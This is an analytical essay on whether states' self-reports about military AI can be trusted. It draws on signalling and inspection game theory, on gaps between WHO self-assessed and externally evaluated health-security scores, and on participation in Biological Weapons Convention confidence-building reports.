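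Most real cases fall in between. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that the sender then reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The closer the sender's interests are to the receiver's, the more ranges are possible. Suppose a state asks a donor for help with testing its military AI. Its true need, t, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The donor wants to give exactly t, while the state wants t + b, with b = 0.1. If the donor trusted exact figures, every state would add 0.1, so the donor could not rely on them.

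A state can still credibly report one of two broad categories, "some help" for needs below 0.3 and "a lot of help" for needs above it. The donor responds with the average of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. A state whose need is exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts. States with smaller needs prefer the smaller amount and states with larger needs prefer the larger one, so no state gains by lying. If each state wants b more than it needs, the boundary lies at 1/2 − 2b, and once b reaches 0.25 reports carry no information. Five distinguishable levels would require b to be below 0.025, so a self-awarded score on a five-point scale may convey much less information than five levels would.

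Messages that have no direct consequences for the sender can also fail when interests coincide. If listeners ignore the messages, speakers have no reason to choose their words carefully, which gives listeners reason to keep ignoring them. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd among people who share a language. Listeners normally start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Two ministries that use "human control" to mean different things lack that starting point.

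### Proof, and what silence means

Self-reports are easier to believe if states can prove what they say. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but cannot misstate them, for instance because the buyer can test the product. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman published essentially the same argument that year.

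Suppose compliant states can prove their compliance and 40 of the 80 do so. The silent group now consists of 40 compliers and 20 violators, so neighbours are 67% confident in each of its members. A silent complier can raise that to 100% by coming forward. With s silent compliers left,

P(complies | silent) = s / (s + 20)

Each compliant state that comes forward makes it less likely that a state still silent is complying. When only 10 compliant states are still silent, confidence that a silent state is complying has fallen to 33%, and in the end only violators stay silent.

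Secret weapons programmes break most of the assumptions behind this result. One is that the relevant fact can be proved. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can prove that she plays at least as well as she just did, but not that she can play no better, since she might be holding back. Arms control usually needs proof of an upper limit, and a state can open every site it has declared without proving that it has declared them all.

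The listener must also be able to tell that something is missing. Milgrom acknowledges that the buyer in his model can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". But neighbours who have never heard of a programme will not notice if a report omits it.

Disclosure must also be harmless to the state making it. If 30 of the compliers would have to expose military secrets to prove their compliance, they may stay silent. Neighbours would then see a 60% chance that a silent state was complying, and the 20 violators could pass for cautious compliers. A ministry may also be silent because it has never tested its system and has nothing to disclose. Finally, the argument holds only if everyone agrees on what counts as good news, but a government may want its allies to think its AI is powerful and its rivals to think it is modest.

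### Reports that are expensive to fake

A state that cannot prove its compliance may still be able to signal it by doing something that a violator would not find worth imitating. In the economist Michael Spence's classic example, a degree can indicate ability even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that able people find it easier to earn.

Suppose secretly breaking the promise gains a violator 10, as long as its neighbours suspect nothing, and a complier values their confidence at 4. If C is what the signal costs a complier and V is what it costs a violator, the signal separates the two when

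C < 4 and V > 10

Inviting neighbours to watch military exercises might make a state's report of its own compliance more believable. A compliant state would face some inconvenience, but a violator would have to train without its forbidden system or risk exposing it.

A long questionnaire does not make a self-report credible, because compliers and violators need about the same effort to complete it. If the burden is 3 for everyone, everyone fills it in. Raising the burden above 10 would make violators give up, but compliers would drop out first. The effort put into a self-assessment is therefore weak evidence of honesty, although it may be good evidence of an interest in learning.

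Even when a suitable signal is available, all senders may behave alike, so the receiver learns nothing. Sobel describes equilibria of this kind, in which nobody gains by changing course alone. When signals do separate better senders from worse ones, the better ones often spend more than they would if the receiver already knew the truth.

### What inspections add

Now suppose an inspection catches half of all violators and never accuses a complier. If inspectors visit all 100 states, they clear 80 compliers and 10 violators:

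P(complies | clean result) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8 / 0.9 ≈ 0.89

| Inspection of 100 states | Compliers cleared | Violators cleared | Compliers among cleared states | Compliers among accused states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One visit, no false alarms | 80 | 10 | 89% | 0% |
| Two independent visits, no false alarms | 80 | 5 | 94% | 0% |
| One visit, 10% of compliers falsely accused | 72 | 10 | 88% | 44% |

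The second visit raises confidence only if it has an independent chance of finding a violation. If both teams see the same approved buildings, confidence stays at 89%. False alarms hardly affect the value of a clean result, but they make an accusation only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

A difference of nine percentage points in a neighbour's confidence can change whether it arms. Farrell and Rabin discuss a "stag hunt", in which two hunters each get 9 if both go after a stag and 7 if both settle for rabbits. If only one goes after the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. Suppose hunting the stag represents military restraint and hunting rabbits represents arming. If a state has confidence q that the other side will restrain itself, restraint yields 9q on average and arming yields 7 + q, so restraint is better only when q exceeds 87.5%. A neighbour with these payoffs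 would arm after reading a self-report, which leaves it 80% confident, but hold back after a clean inspection, which leaves it 89% confident.

Inspections can also stop states from cheating in the first place. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, analysed how to use a fixed number of inspections, and Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, describe how the field grew out of such arms control problems. Suppose a violator who gets caught forfeits the gain of 10 and loses another 40. If p is the chance of getting caught, cheating yields on average

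10(1 − p) − 40p = 10 − 50p

This falls below zero once p, the chance of detection, exceeds 20%. An inspection may find nothing, and *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) separates the chance of an inspection from the chance that it catches a violator. If each inspection catches half of violators, the chance of an inspection must exceed 40% for the chance of detection to exceed 20%.

The 89% figure assumes that the number of violators stays at 20. If states know that inspectors will come, a 50% chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable for any state that would gain less than 40. Some of the 20 would then comply, and a clean result would deserve more confidence. The remaining violators would be those that valued the forbidden system most.

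Timing matters as well. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, studied an inspector who has fewer visits than time periods and faces a state that can count the visits. With two periods and one visit, the average inspection rate is 50%, well above the 20% threshold. Even if a visit always detects a violation in the same period, the state can still expect to gain by cheating, because an early visit leaves the second period uninspected. The inspector's best strategy is to visit in the first period with probability 1/6 and otherwise in the second. The state's expected gain is then about 1.7, whether it cheats immediately or waits and cheats only if the visit has already happened.

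Inspectors have incentives of their own. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, a 2025 paper, describes the standard game, in which inspecting costs k and catching a violator is worth r. In equilibrium the violation rate is k/r. If k is 2 and r is 10, 20% of states cheat, as in the example. Harsher penalties don't change that rate, because inspectors respond by inspecting less often. The paper uses evolutionary models to overcome such limits of the classical analysis.

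An inspector who commits in advance to a random schedule also avoids this result. Von Stengel, building on work by Michael Maschler, shows that the state then acts legally as long as the inspector has inspections left. An agreement that fixes how often inspectors come may therefore deter more than one that lets them inspect at their discretion.

O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, argued that a verification system can produce more ambiguous evidence than another and still be better at deterring violations and avoiding false alarms.

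### Why states may refuse inspections

Inspections are cheap compared with an arms race, yet states rarely accept them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. In its model, one state could arm secretly, and another could respond by attacking or building up its own forces. Both would save money by agreeing to limit their arms.

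The watching state needs a high enough chance of detecting a violation. The other state needs assurance that monitoring will not reveal so much about its forces that the watcher would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal. If τ is the chance that monitoring detects cheating, a deal requires

τ(min) ≤ τ ≤ τ(max)

In the example, the minimum is 20%. Suppose satellites and spies provide 10%. Inspectors could provide 50%, but to provide more than 15% they would have to enter command centres whose layout would help an attacker. No level of monitoring is then both informative and safe enough. If redesigned inspections could avoid the command centres and raise the safe maximum to 30%, a deal would become possible.

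Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring did not reduce security, the two states would always reach a deal, however fast one of them could arm. With perfect monitoring, neither state would be in a worse military position than in an unrestricted arms race, and both would save the cost of the race. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both sides can arm.

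The minimum level of monitoring rises when cheating would work quickly or shift the balance of power sharply. Monitoring must also be more intrusive when the forbidden item is small or resembles civilian goods. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar impact, and military AI software resembles cyber weapons more than warships. Its civilian value adds another difficulty. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma of states that may want to curb military competition over a technology without giving up its civilian uses.

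Coe and Vaynman's historical cases fit the theory well. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would expose what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union gave up the idea of inspections "anytime anywhere" and agreed on narrower ones for their treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors used a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

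Silence can mislead when disclosure is dangerous, as it was for Iraq. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed inspections that might have helped its enemies overthrow Saddam Hussein. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, as Milgrom's buyer would have.

The arms races in these cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the cases are important, but this share does not show how often the trade-off decided the outcome. Officials can also cite secrecy when they dislike an agreement for other reasons. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opposition is hard to overcome mainly because the trade-off rules out monitoring strict enough to satisfy the sceptics.

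When no level of monitoring suits both sides, the model predicts that they will not limit arms. Exchanging voluntary reports may then be the only arrangement both accept, since each state decides what to reveal and neither has to give up a weapon. But the reports are uninformative because states can choose what to omit. A complier leaves out details that would help an attacker, and a violator uses the same excuse to leave out its violation. The neighbours still depend on the 10% chance of detection by satellites and spies, and their confidence stays close to 80%. Reporting also carries some risk, since readers may infer things the report does not disclose, as Coe and Vaynman note.

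In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic political upheaval can push rivals towards agreement. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. A lightly monitored agreement may therefore build on existing restraint.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could ease the trade-off by inspecting everything and reporting only whether a state complies. Both sides would have to trust it to be impartial and to keep the other's spies out.

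### Where a self-report still helps

Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for a statement about the speaker's intentions. The statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if, once others believe it, the speaker has a reason to follow through. If two states fly surveillance drones over the same strait and neither wants a collision, the message "our drones will stay below 300 metres" passes both tests, because a false statement would endanger the sender's own drones. Free, unverified reports can therefore reduce accidents even between rivals.

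A promise of restraint is harder to believe. If each state would rather arm whatever the other does, the promise is neither self-committing nor self-signalling. In the stag hunt, the promise is self-committing because each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other. But it is not self-signalling, because a state that plans to arm would also like its neighbour to hold back. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such talk achieves nothing. Farrell and Rabin think his argument has merit but suspect that talking would help a good deal.

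Requests for help are credible up to a point, as in the donor example, at least if rivals cannot read them. An admission of weakness is often easier to believe than a boast, although a state may confess to something minor to look candid.

Reports also matter if someone may later contradict them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* examines senders who can lie but are penalised for it, a case between cheap talk and provable disclosure. Senders inflate their claims, and receivers can tell only some senders apart. In the running example, suppose there are no inspections but leaks expose 10% of violators. Cheating then yields 10 × 0.9 − 40 × 0.1 = 5 on average, so states still gain from it. They would lose on average if the penalty rose from 40 to more than 90. A signed report could help raise the penalty that far if other states punished a proven lie much more severely than a violation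 the state had said nothing about. The report would have to state facts that a leak could disprove.

A second informed source can help too. Sobel reviews models in which two senders know the same fact and report it separately. The receiver can sometimes learn the whole truth by comparing their messages, if neither sender is too biased. A ministry and its supplier could report separately on the same AI system, though they would share an interest in hiding some of its failures.

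### What the models leave out

In the standard models, the sender knows the truth before the game begins, but a defence ministry often does not know whether it is keeping its promise. Some of the 20 violators may be breaking the promise because a contractor changed a system without telling anyone. If a self-assessment alerts the minister to the violation and the minister stops it, compliance rises above 80%. The models cannot capture this benefit because the state in them is a single actor that already knows everything about itself.

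*Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei 2015) relaxes part of this assumption by letting the sender decide what to find out. When learning takes resources and the receiver cannot observe it, the sender learns only what it is willing to share. A ministry that must publish its findings might therefore avoid looking for embarrassing ones, as well as omitting those it has. But Pei still models the sender as a single decision-maker, which leaves out the rivalries and lost files of a real bureaucracy.

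People may also be more honest than the theory implies. Farrell and Rabin cite an experiment in which bargainers who could talk did better than the theoretical maximum, and they suggest that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie. Whether defence ministries do so is an empirical question. The quantities in the example are also empirical, and nobody has measured what a state gains by hiding a military AI system or how much its rivals would punish it. The tendency to exaggerate, b in the donor example, is easier to study because researchers can compare states' self-assessment scores with scores given by outsiders.

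## States graded by themselves and by outsiders

The most direct comparison between how states and outsiders grade the same thing comes from global health security, the effort to stop epidemics before they cross borders. Many governments have graded one of their capacities, such as laboratory testing, in the same year that a visiting team graded it on a similar scale, so researchers can subtract one grade from the other.

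### How the World Health Organization came to use two tools

The International Health Regulations require 196 states to score themselves every year. The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a questionnaire for this in 2010 and replaced it in 2018 with the State Party Self-Assessment Annual Reporting tool (SPAR). The 2021 edition has 35 indicators under 15 headings. For each indicator, the government chooses a level from 1 to 5, and each level has a list of attributes the state must have to claim it.

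*Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan* (Njuguna, Vandi and colleagues, 2023) describes Sierra Leone's procedure for self-assessment. Officials responsible for human health, animal health, the environment and national security meet for two or three days at the end of the year. They split into groups, discuss the evidence for each score and then defend their proposed scores before the whole meeting.

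When Ebola broke out in West Africa in 2014, self-assessment was the only regular check on countries' capacity to control infectious disease. Only 60 countries sent WHO a self-assessment that year, according to *Are countries' self-reported assessments of their capacity for infectious disease control reliable?* (Tsai and Tipayamongkholgul, 2020). Many of the panels that reviewed the epidemic concluded that the reports did not necessarily show accurately what countries could do. At the World Health Assembly in May 2015, WHO's member states backed a move away from relying on self-assessment alone.

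The result was the voluntary Joint External Evaluation (JEE), which WHO introduced in February 2016. A government asks for an evaluation and scores itself first. A team of outside experts then visits for a week, reviews the evidence with officials and sets the final scores. WHO recommends repeating this every four or five years and publishes the reports. The experts still depend heavily on what the government shows them, so their scores may also be wrong.

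### The size of the gap

In *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity*, Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues (2026) found 108 cases, across 93 states, in which a state had completed both assessments in the same calendar year between 2016 and 2023. Experts at WHO headquarters matched the indicators that measured the same thing in both assessments, which produced 1,445 pairs of scores.

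The researchers multiplied each level by 20, so if a government puts its laboratories at level 4 and the visitors put them at level 3, the gap is 20 points. Across all the pairs, states scored themselves an average of 13.2 points higher than the visitors did (95% confidence interval 10.3 to 16.0), or about two thirds of a level.

The average conceals a large change over time:

| Period | Evaluations | Matched indicators | Average gap (self-score minus outside score) |
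|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to January 2018 | 52 | 11 | 20 points |
| February 2018 to December 2020 | 31 | 9 | 8 points |
| January 2021 to June 2022 | 3 | 10 | Slightly wider, but from only three states |
| July 2022 to December 2023 | 22 | 28 | 6 points |

Almost half of the evaluations come from the first period, which raises the overall figure. Weighted by number of evaluations, the 8-point and 6-point gaps average about 7 points.

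In the latest period, governments' and visitors' scores showed no statistically significant difference on 25 of the 28 matched indicators. This is limited evidence of agreement, because with 22 evaluations a real gap of several points can easily fail to reach significance. Two of the three exceptions concerned infections in hospitals and clinics. The third concerned the national focal point, the office that deals with WHO under the Regulations and plays a central part in the self-assessment. Governments rated that office's work higher than the visitors did, as one would expect if the office was grading itself, although one indicator out of 28 could also stand out by chance.

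The two scores differed most for states of middling capacity, between 40 and 80 points. This is partly because Bishowkarma and colleagues sorted states by the average of their two scores, which limits how far apart the scores can be. If the average is 90, they can be no further apart than 100 and 80, but if it is 60, they could be as far apart as 100 and 20. Bishowkarma and colleagues also suspect that the wording of levels 3 and 4 contributes, because it leaves more room for judgement. The gap is awkward for donors because it is hard to tell which middling states have serious weaknesses.

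Regional differences are harder to interpret. The gap was 22.9 points in South-East Asia and 8.0 in Europe, but 70% of the South-East Asian evaluations came from the first period, compared with a third of the European ones. The regional comparison is therefore partly a comparison of old and new questionnaires.

A state's self-score can be too high and still be informative. *An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations (IHR) core capacity scores* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared the overall scores of 96 countries and found a correlation of 0.92 between self-scores and outside scores, although the outside scores were lower. If every state overstated its score by exactly 13 points, the correlation would be perfect and a reader could correct the scores by subtracting 13. This correction works less well for single capacities, where the correlations ranged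 from 0.51 to 0.79 and were lowest for human resources.

Human resources was also the only item on which an earlier study found no significant average gap in either of the two years it examined. The two studies used different editions of the self-assessment, but together they suggest that averages can agree even when some states rate themselves much too high and others much too low. The 6-point gap of 2022–2023 could hide similar errors by individual states.

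### Flattery, vague questions and different standards

The earlier study, *Is countries' transparency associated with gaps between countries' self and external evaluations* (Tsai and Turbat, 2020), examined whether governments were inflating their own scores. Tsai and Turbat reasoned that this would be harder where journalists and citizens could contradict the government. They compared civil liberties ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that grades political freedom, with the gaps between self and external evaluations for 74 countries.

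The result did not fit the hypothesis. More developed countries had about three times the odds of a large gap. Civil liberties made no significant difference once Tsai and Turbat took development into account, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. Their suggested explanation, which they did not test, is that rich countries have many experts of their own, who disagreed with the visitors about what the standards meant. They also found that some unfree states gave themselves 100 on more than 80% of the items despite low development and few doctors and nurses. Disagreement about standards does not explain those scores well.

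Tsai and Turbat also noticed that self-scores fell on every item between 2016 and 2017, as the outside evaluations were starting. Governments may have learned from the visits what a high score required. Or they may have become more careful because evaluators might soon contradict them, which would fit the game-theory argument that a report deserves more trust when someone else can check it. The data are not enough to distinguish these two explanations, and in some countries capacity may really have declined for lack of money.

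There is better evidence that the questions affected the scores. *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities* (Razavi, Collins and colleagues, 2021) compared the 2018 editions of both tools line by line. Of SPAR's 24 indicators, 13 directly matched the JEE, the outside evaluation, and another 10 covered the same subject in less detail. For example, SPAR had one indicator on emergency communication, while the JEE had five, including one on dealing with misinformation. A ministry with a press office but no plan for rumours could honestly give itself a good mark on SPAR and do badly on the JEE.

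The two tools also differed in scope. Unlike the JEE, SPAR had no indicators on vaccination, and it hardly covered antibiotic resistance, so their overall scores partly measure different subjects. Comparing only matched indicators avoids this problem. But Bishowkarma and colleagues think that even on these indicators, self-assessors may have checked only that a capacity existed, while visitors looked for proof that it worked. An emergency plan that nobody had rehearsed, for example, would then score higher in a self-assessment.

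WHO's revisions addressed several of these problems. The questionnaire used before 2018 had no five-level scale, so the 20-point gap in the first period comes from a rough conversion. Later editions described each level in steps. They also separated infection control from monitoring infections that patients catch in hospital. Agreement on both improved considerably, though a significant difference remained.

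Sierra Leone's experience shows how much a change of questions can alter a state's self-scores, even without outside assessors. Between the visits, its officials scored themselves each year using the JEE's questions. Their score for human health rose from 44% in 2018 to 57% in 2020, then dropped to 51% in 2021, when they switched to a new and stricter edition. Njuguna and colleagues attribute the drop to the new edition. The drop of six percentage points was as large as the remaining worldwide gap between self-scores and outside scores.

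Better questions may not explain all of the narrowing. Bishowkarma and colleagues paired each state's own score with the outsiders' score from the same calendar year, regardless of which came first. A government that received its visitors in March and filled in SPAR in December already knew the outsiders' scores and could copy them. The set of states also changed from one period to the next, so the later ones may have been more candid.

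Every state in the study had chosen to be evaluated and had found the money and political support for it. More than half of the evaluations took place in Africa and only two in the Americas. Governments that expect an embarrassing result can decline, so the gap may be wider among states that never invited a team. Everyone who wrote the study works for WHO, and a finding that WHO's tools have improved reflects well on their employer. Tsai and Turbat, who work at a university in Taiwan, found an even larger gap in the early years, which supports the finding that the gap was large at first. The evidence that it has since narrowed comes mainly from WHO's own research, including an earlier comparison that put the gap at 18 points in 2017 and half a point in 2018.

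### Whether the scores predict anything

A state and an outside assessor can agree and both be wrong about how the state would cope with an epidemic. The most encouraging evidence that self-scores are related to actual outcomes comes from Europe. In *Systemic resilience to cross‐border infectious disease threat events in Europe*, Semenza, Sewe and colleagues (2019) studied 135 outbreaks and similar events that began in one EU country and threatened others between 2010 and 2016. A 10% rise in a country's average self-score was associated with a 19% fall in the rate of such events.

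Semenza and colleagues followed the same countries over time, so fixed differences between countries such as Sweden and Romania are unlikely to explain the result. But a government that starts to take public health seriously may raise its scores and prevent outbreaks by other means in the same years. Outside Europe, the estimated fall was 14% and not statistically significant, partly because the European agency that supplied the data had recorded few events there.

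Using 907 outbreak reports from 2016, Tsai and Tipayamongkholgul also found that outbreaks in countries with low self-scores were more likely to spread or become an international concern. The result is fragile, because with the 2017 scores the link appeared only after statistical adjustment for factors such as wealth and travel. Before adjustment, low-scoring countries accounted for 31% of the well-controlled outbreaks and only 22% of the worst ones.

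*When indicators fail* (Fukuda-Parr, 2022) calls countries' self-assessed SPAR scores an extremely poor predictor of how they responded to COVID-19. It argues that powerful countries had reason not to draw attention to the scores, which would have exposed their own failings. Scores from external evaluators did little better. *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (Jain, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) found that among 91 countries, higher scores went with fewer deaths from other infectious diseases but not with fewer from COVID-19. Three months into the pandemic, the higher-scoring countries had recorded more COVID-19 deaths.

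Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality outcomes* that the United States had scored 82% in its joint external evaluation and Bangladesh 46%, yet the American death rate from COVID-19 was four times as high. The American population is older, which accounts for some of the difference. The researchers also found that higher scores went with more reported infections across 96 countries, possibly because well-prepared countries tested more people.

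*Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* (Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer, 2023) makes that possibility central to its defence of the scores. A country with good laboratories and honest statistics counts more of its COVID-19 deaths, so it can look worse than a country that misses them. The paper cites a study that avoided this problem by estimating excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) and found fewer in better-prepared countries. However, that study used the Global Health Security Index, a separate ranking that also measures public trust and government effectiveness, so its findings do not validate SPAR or the JEE.

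Stoto and colleagues also argue that WHO designed the tools to hold states to their obligations and to find gaps, and that laboratories and plans are necessary but not sufficient for a good response, because leaders still have to use them and the public has to trust those leaders. This argument is persuasive if the purpose of the tools is to show what a state lacks. It is less helpful to a neighbouring government that wants to know whether the next outbreak will be contained, because a good score leaves out much of what decides the outcome.

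Satria, Tsai and Turbat (2022) found in *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* that 98 of the 154 states they examined raised their self-scores in 2020, during the pandemic. They had expected scores to fall. Some of the increases were probably justified, because laboratories and emergency services received a lot of money and equipment that year. Among high-income countries, 26 of 44 did not raise their scores, perhaps because the pandemic had shown them weaknesses they had overlooked. Without an outside score for the same year, nobody can tell whether a state improved or scored itself generously.

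### The same questions for both sides in aviation

Aviation safety assessments avoid some of these difficulties. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise airlines, airports and air traffic control. Governments also assess themselves using the same questions as the auditors, so a gap between the two sets of answers cannot come from mismatched questions, as it could with WHO's tools. Member states have to accept the audits, so there is less risk that only the confident ones take part. An audit can also have commercial consequences, because other countries may restrict a state's airlines if ICAO finds a serious safety problem.

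### From health ministries to military AI

WHO's experience suggests that a questionnaire on AI should describe each grade and ask for the evidence behind it, so that honest assessors have less to disagree about. A question such as "How adequate is your testing?" lets states answer generously, which produced large gaps in 2016. The questionnaire could instead allow a defence ministry to claim level 3 only if people outside the project had tested the system on data from the terrain where the army expects to fight, and level 4 only if they had repeated the test after every major update.

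WHO could also see which questions states and outsiders answered differently, because both had answered them. A new AI scheme that relied on self-assessment alone would lack this comparison, and its designers might keep a misleading question for years. It would help if even a few states let a trusted ally score them on the same form.

The 6-point gap itself does not apply to military AI, because a health ministry that admits to slow laboratories may gain a grant, while an army that admits a weakness helps its enemies. The states in WHO's data had also agreed to let foreign experts in, which many governments would refuse for a weapons programme. The error could also run in the opposite direction, since an armed force that wants to surprise its rivals, or to avoid provoking them, has reason to grade its AI too low.

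## Who reports when reporting is voluntary

The International Health Regulations require their parties to score themselves every year. Several arms control schemes also rely on forms, but governments are not legally required to complete them. The schemes' records therefore show which governments report voluntarily. One of the longest such records comes from the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975. The convention has 189 parties and no inspectors. The Implementation Support Unit, a four-person UN office in Geneva, collects the parties' reports.

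### What the forms cover

In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information every year to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Experts drew up the first forms in 1987, and in 1991 the parties expanded the exchange from four subjects to eight. The forms have changed little since, except that the parties deleted one on contacts between scientists in 2011.

Six forms remain. A government lists its most secure laboratories and describes its biodefence programme, meaning research on protection against biological attack. It also reports unusual outbreaks of disease, its policy on publishing research, the laws that put the convention into effect, its past offensive and defensive programmes, and the plants that make human vaccines. On a cover sheet, it can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each form. Reports are due by 15 April and cover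 the previous calendar year.

Governments report facts in these forms without grading themselves, so the reports are closer to declarations than to self-assessments. But Daniel Feakes, who heads the support unit, told the parties in August 2025 that the reports were "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification", according to a United Nations transcript (2025). Treaties often pair declarations with inspections, and Feakes was warning that the forms were not designed to judge whether a state obeys the convention.

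The forms date from the end of the Cold War, when the main worry was a large, secret state programme making battlefield weapons. Shearer, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *BWC confidence-building measures*, interviewed diplomats and experts who doubted that the questions were still relevant. The forms may miss dangerous work done in laboratories below the highest level of containment. Floor space and staff numbers reveal less than they used to, because modern methods need less of both. News of outbreaks now appears online long before the annual reports. A government could complete the forms truthfully and still leave out much of the research that other governments would want to know about.

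Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings since 2006, writes in CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) that simpler forms might attract more governments but yield less useful information, while longer ones might put governments off. States can also use new questions to accuse one another. Russia has proposed that states report their military biological work on other countries' territory, and several of the people Shearer and colleagues interviewed thought the motive was political. One interviewee would have liked the information but could not take the proposal seriously because of who was making it and why.

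### Forty years of returns

Before 2021, no more than half of the parties sent in a report in any year. Shearer and colleagues count 104 reports for 2023, leaving out duplicates, and only 31 of those were public. The total reached 113 in 2024, or about 60% of the parties. By 12 September 2025, parties had sent in 108 reports for that year, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025) predicted a new record in a background paper.

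Other figures from Feakes's briefing also show growth:

| | 2020 | 2025, by mid-August |
|---|---|---|
| Parties that had never reported | 62 | 35 |
| Reports received by the April deadline | 39 | 67 |
| Parties reporting for the first time | 1 | 9 |

Sixty-three parties reported in all six of those years. Another 35 had never reported, and the remaining 91 had reported at some point but not every year. The annual total therefore depends heavily on governments that report only in some years.

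The support unit has helped to increase the number of reports. Since 2022 it has run 55 training activities for people from 145 parties, and in 2024 it opened a new website for submitting and searching reports. But the number of reports had been growing since about 2018, so the recent training cannot fully explain the increase.

The absence of a report is weak evidence of a state's intentions. Silence would suggest guilt only if honest states were able to report, and many are not. The officials responsible for the forms often have no legal authority to demand information from other ministries. When the support unit polled about 60 such officials at a workshop in 2024, almost half said they needed guidance or significant help. At the 2025 talks, Bhutan argued that the main obstacle was a lack of resources, not political will (CBW Events, *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock*,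 2025). Because dozens of overstretched governments don't report, one with something to hide can also stay silent without attracting attention.

A state with a secret weapons programme can still submit reports. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange in the late 1980s while running a vast secret weapons programme, which Russia partly acknowledged in 1992. Its reports counted towards the participation figures like any other state's. Those figures measure how many governments are willing and able to complete a form, not whether the contents are true.

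### What reporting does for the state that reports

Shearer and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University provide the best evidence on what governments gain from the exercise. Between May 2023 and January 2024, they interviewed 53 people from 24 countries. Of these, 38 worked on or with national delegations and 15 were independent experts.

Many delegations said that filling in the forms taught them about their own country. The official in charge has to ask several ministries, and often universities and companies, what they are doing, and may find a laboratory or a new regulation that the foreign ministry did not know about. The official also learns whom to call next time. Some governments discovered gaps in their laws, particularly when they compared their arrangements with other states'. Interviewees from poorer countries valued the reports as a way to find partners and assistance, and donors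 can use them to see who needs help.

Nobody has measured these benefits. The interviewees were describing their own work, and 17 of the 23 interviews with delegations were with ones that report regularly. About half of the invitations to delegations went unanswered. The study therefore provides much less evidence about why some governments never start reporting.

Those who do report disagree about whether they have to. In 1986 the parties called the measures "politically binding". Some delegations read the phrase as a commitment like any other decision of a review conference, and others read it as permission to opt out. At the 2025 talks several speakers proposed making the reports mandatory. But some of the people Shearer and colleagues interviewed would accept a legal duty to report only as part of a wider package that included verification.

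Effort is the more practical obstacle. The first report takes by far the most work, and after that officials can update the previous year's version. Of the 128 parties that had first reported by 2020, 88 went on to report in at least half of the following years. Excluding the states that had reported consistently since the system's first five years, the figure was 54 of 90. This suggests that reporting can become a habit, though a government with enough staff to write one report is also more likely to have enough to write a second. Japan has promoted a gradual approach in which newcomers begin with a single form and add others as they can.

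The same few officials may also have to complete the WHO's annual self-assessment, prepare for its external evaluation and report to the UN Security Council on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. The overlap wastes effort, but a well-organised government could collect the information once and reuse it. Some governments restrict access to their biological weapons reports while publishing similar or more sensitive details in the health assessments. A few may not realise they are doing so, having chosen the restricted option years ago and never reviewed it.

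### Few readers

Governments make little use of each other's reports. In the 2024 workshop poll, 29% of the officials said they never looked at other states' reports, 30% said they hardly ever did, and only 7% said they read them regularly. These officials write the reports for their own governments, so other departments probably read them even less, although intelligence agencies may be an exception.

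The support unit publishes statistics on participation, but it can't fill the gap because it has neither the staff nor the mandate to analyse what states submit. Governments that do their own analysis tend to pick out a few reports, such as those of neighbours or of states they already suspect. Language is another barrier, since states may write in any of the six official UN languages. One interviewee recalled an estimate of about $1 million a year for human translation, nearly half of the convention's annual budget. The new website offers automatic translation only for public reports, because it relies on outside software. A government that keeps its report from the public therefore also makes it harder for other governments to read. About 65% of reports were restricted in 2025.

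A reader who finds something odd in a report has no routine way to ask about it. The convention provides for formal consultations, but these can feel like an accusation, and few delegations had raised questions with each other privately. Many of the interviewees wanted a friendlier process in which states could ask for context without seeming to conduct an audit. Similarly, 77% of the officials polled at the workshop saw value in discussing the reports together.

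According to Shearer and colleagues, governments see little use in the reports because few states send them and nobody analyses them. Governments therefore put little effort into their own reports, which makes the collection even less useful. The exchanges that diplomats have proposed for military AI could easily develop the same problem. Paying a small staff to read the reports and send back questions might improve these exchanges more than a longer questionnaire would.

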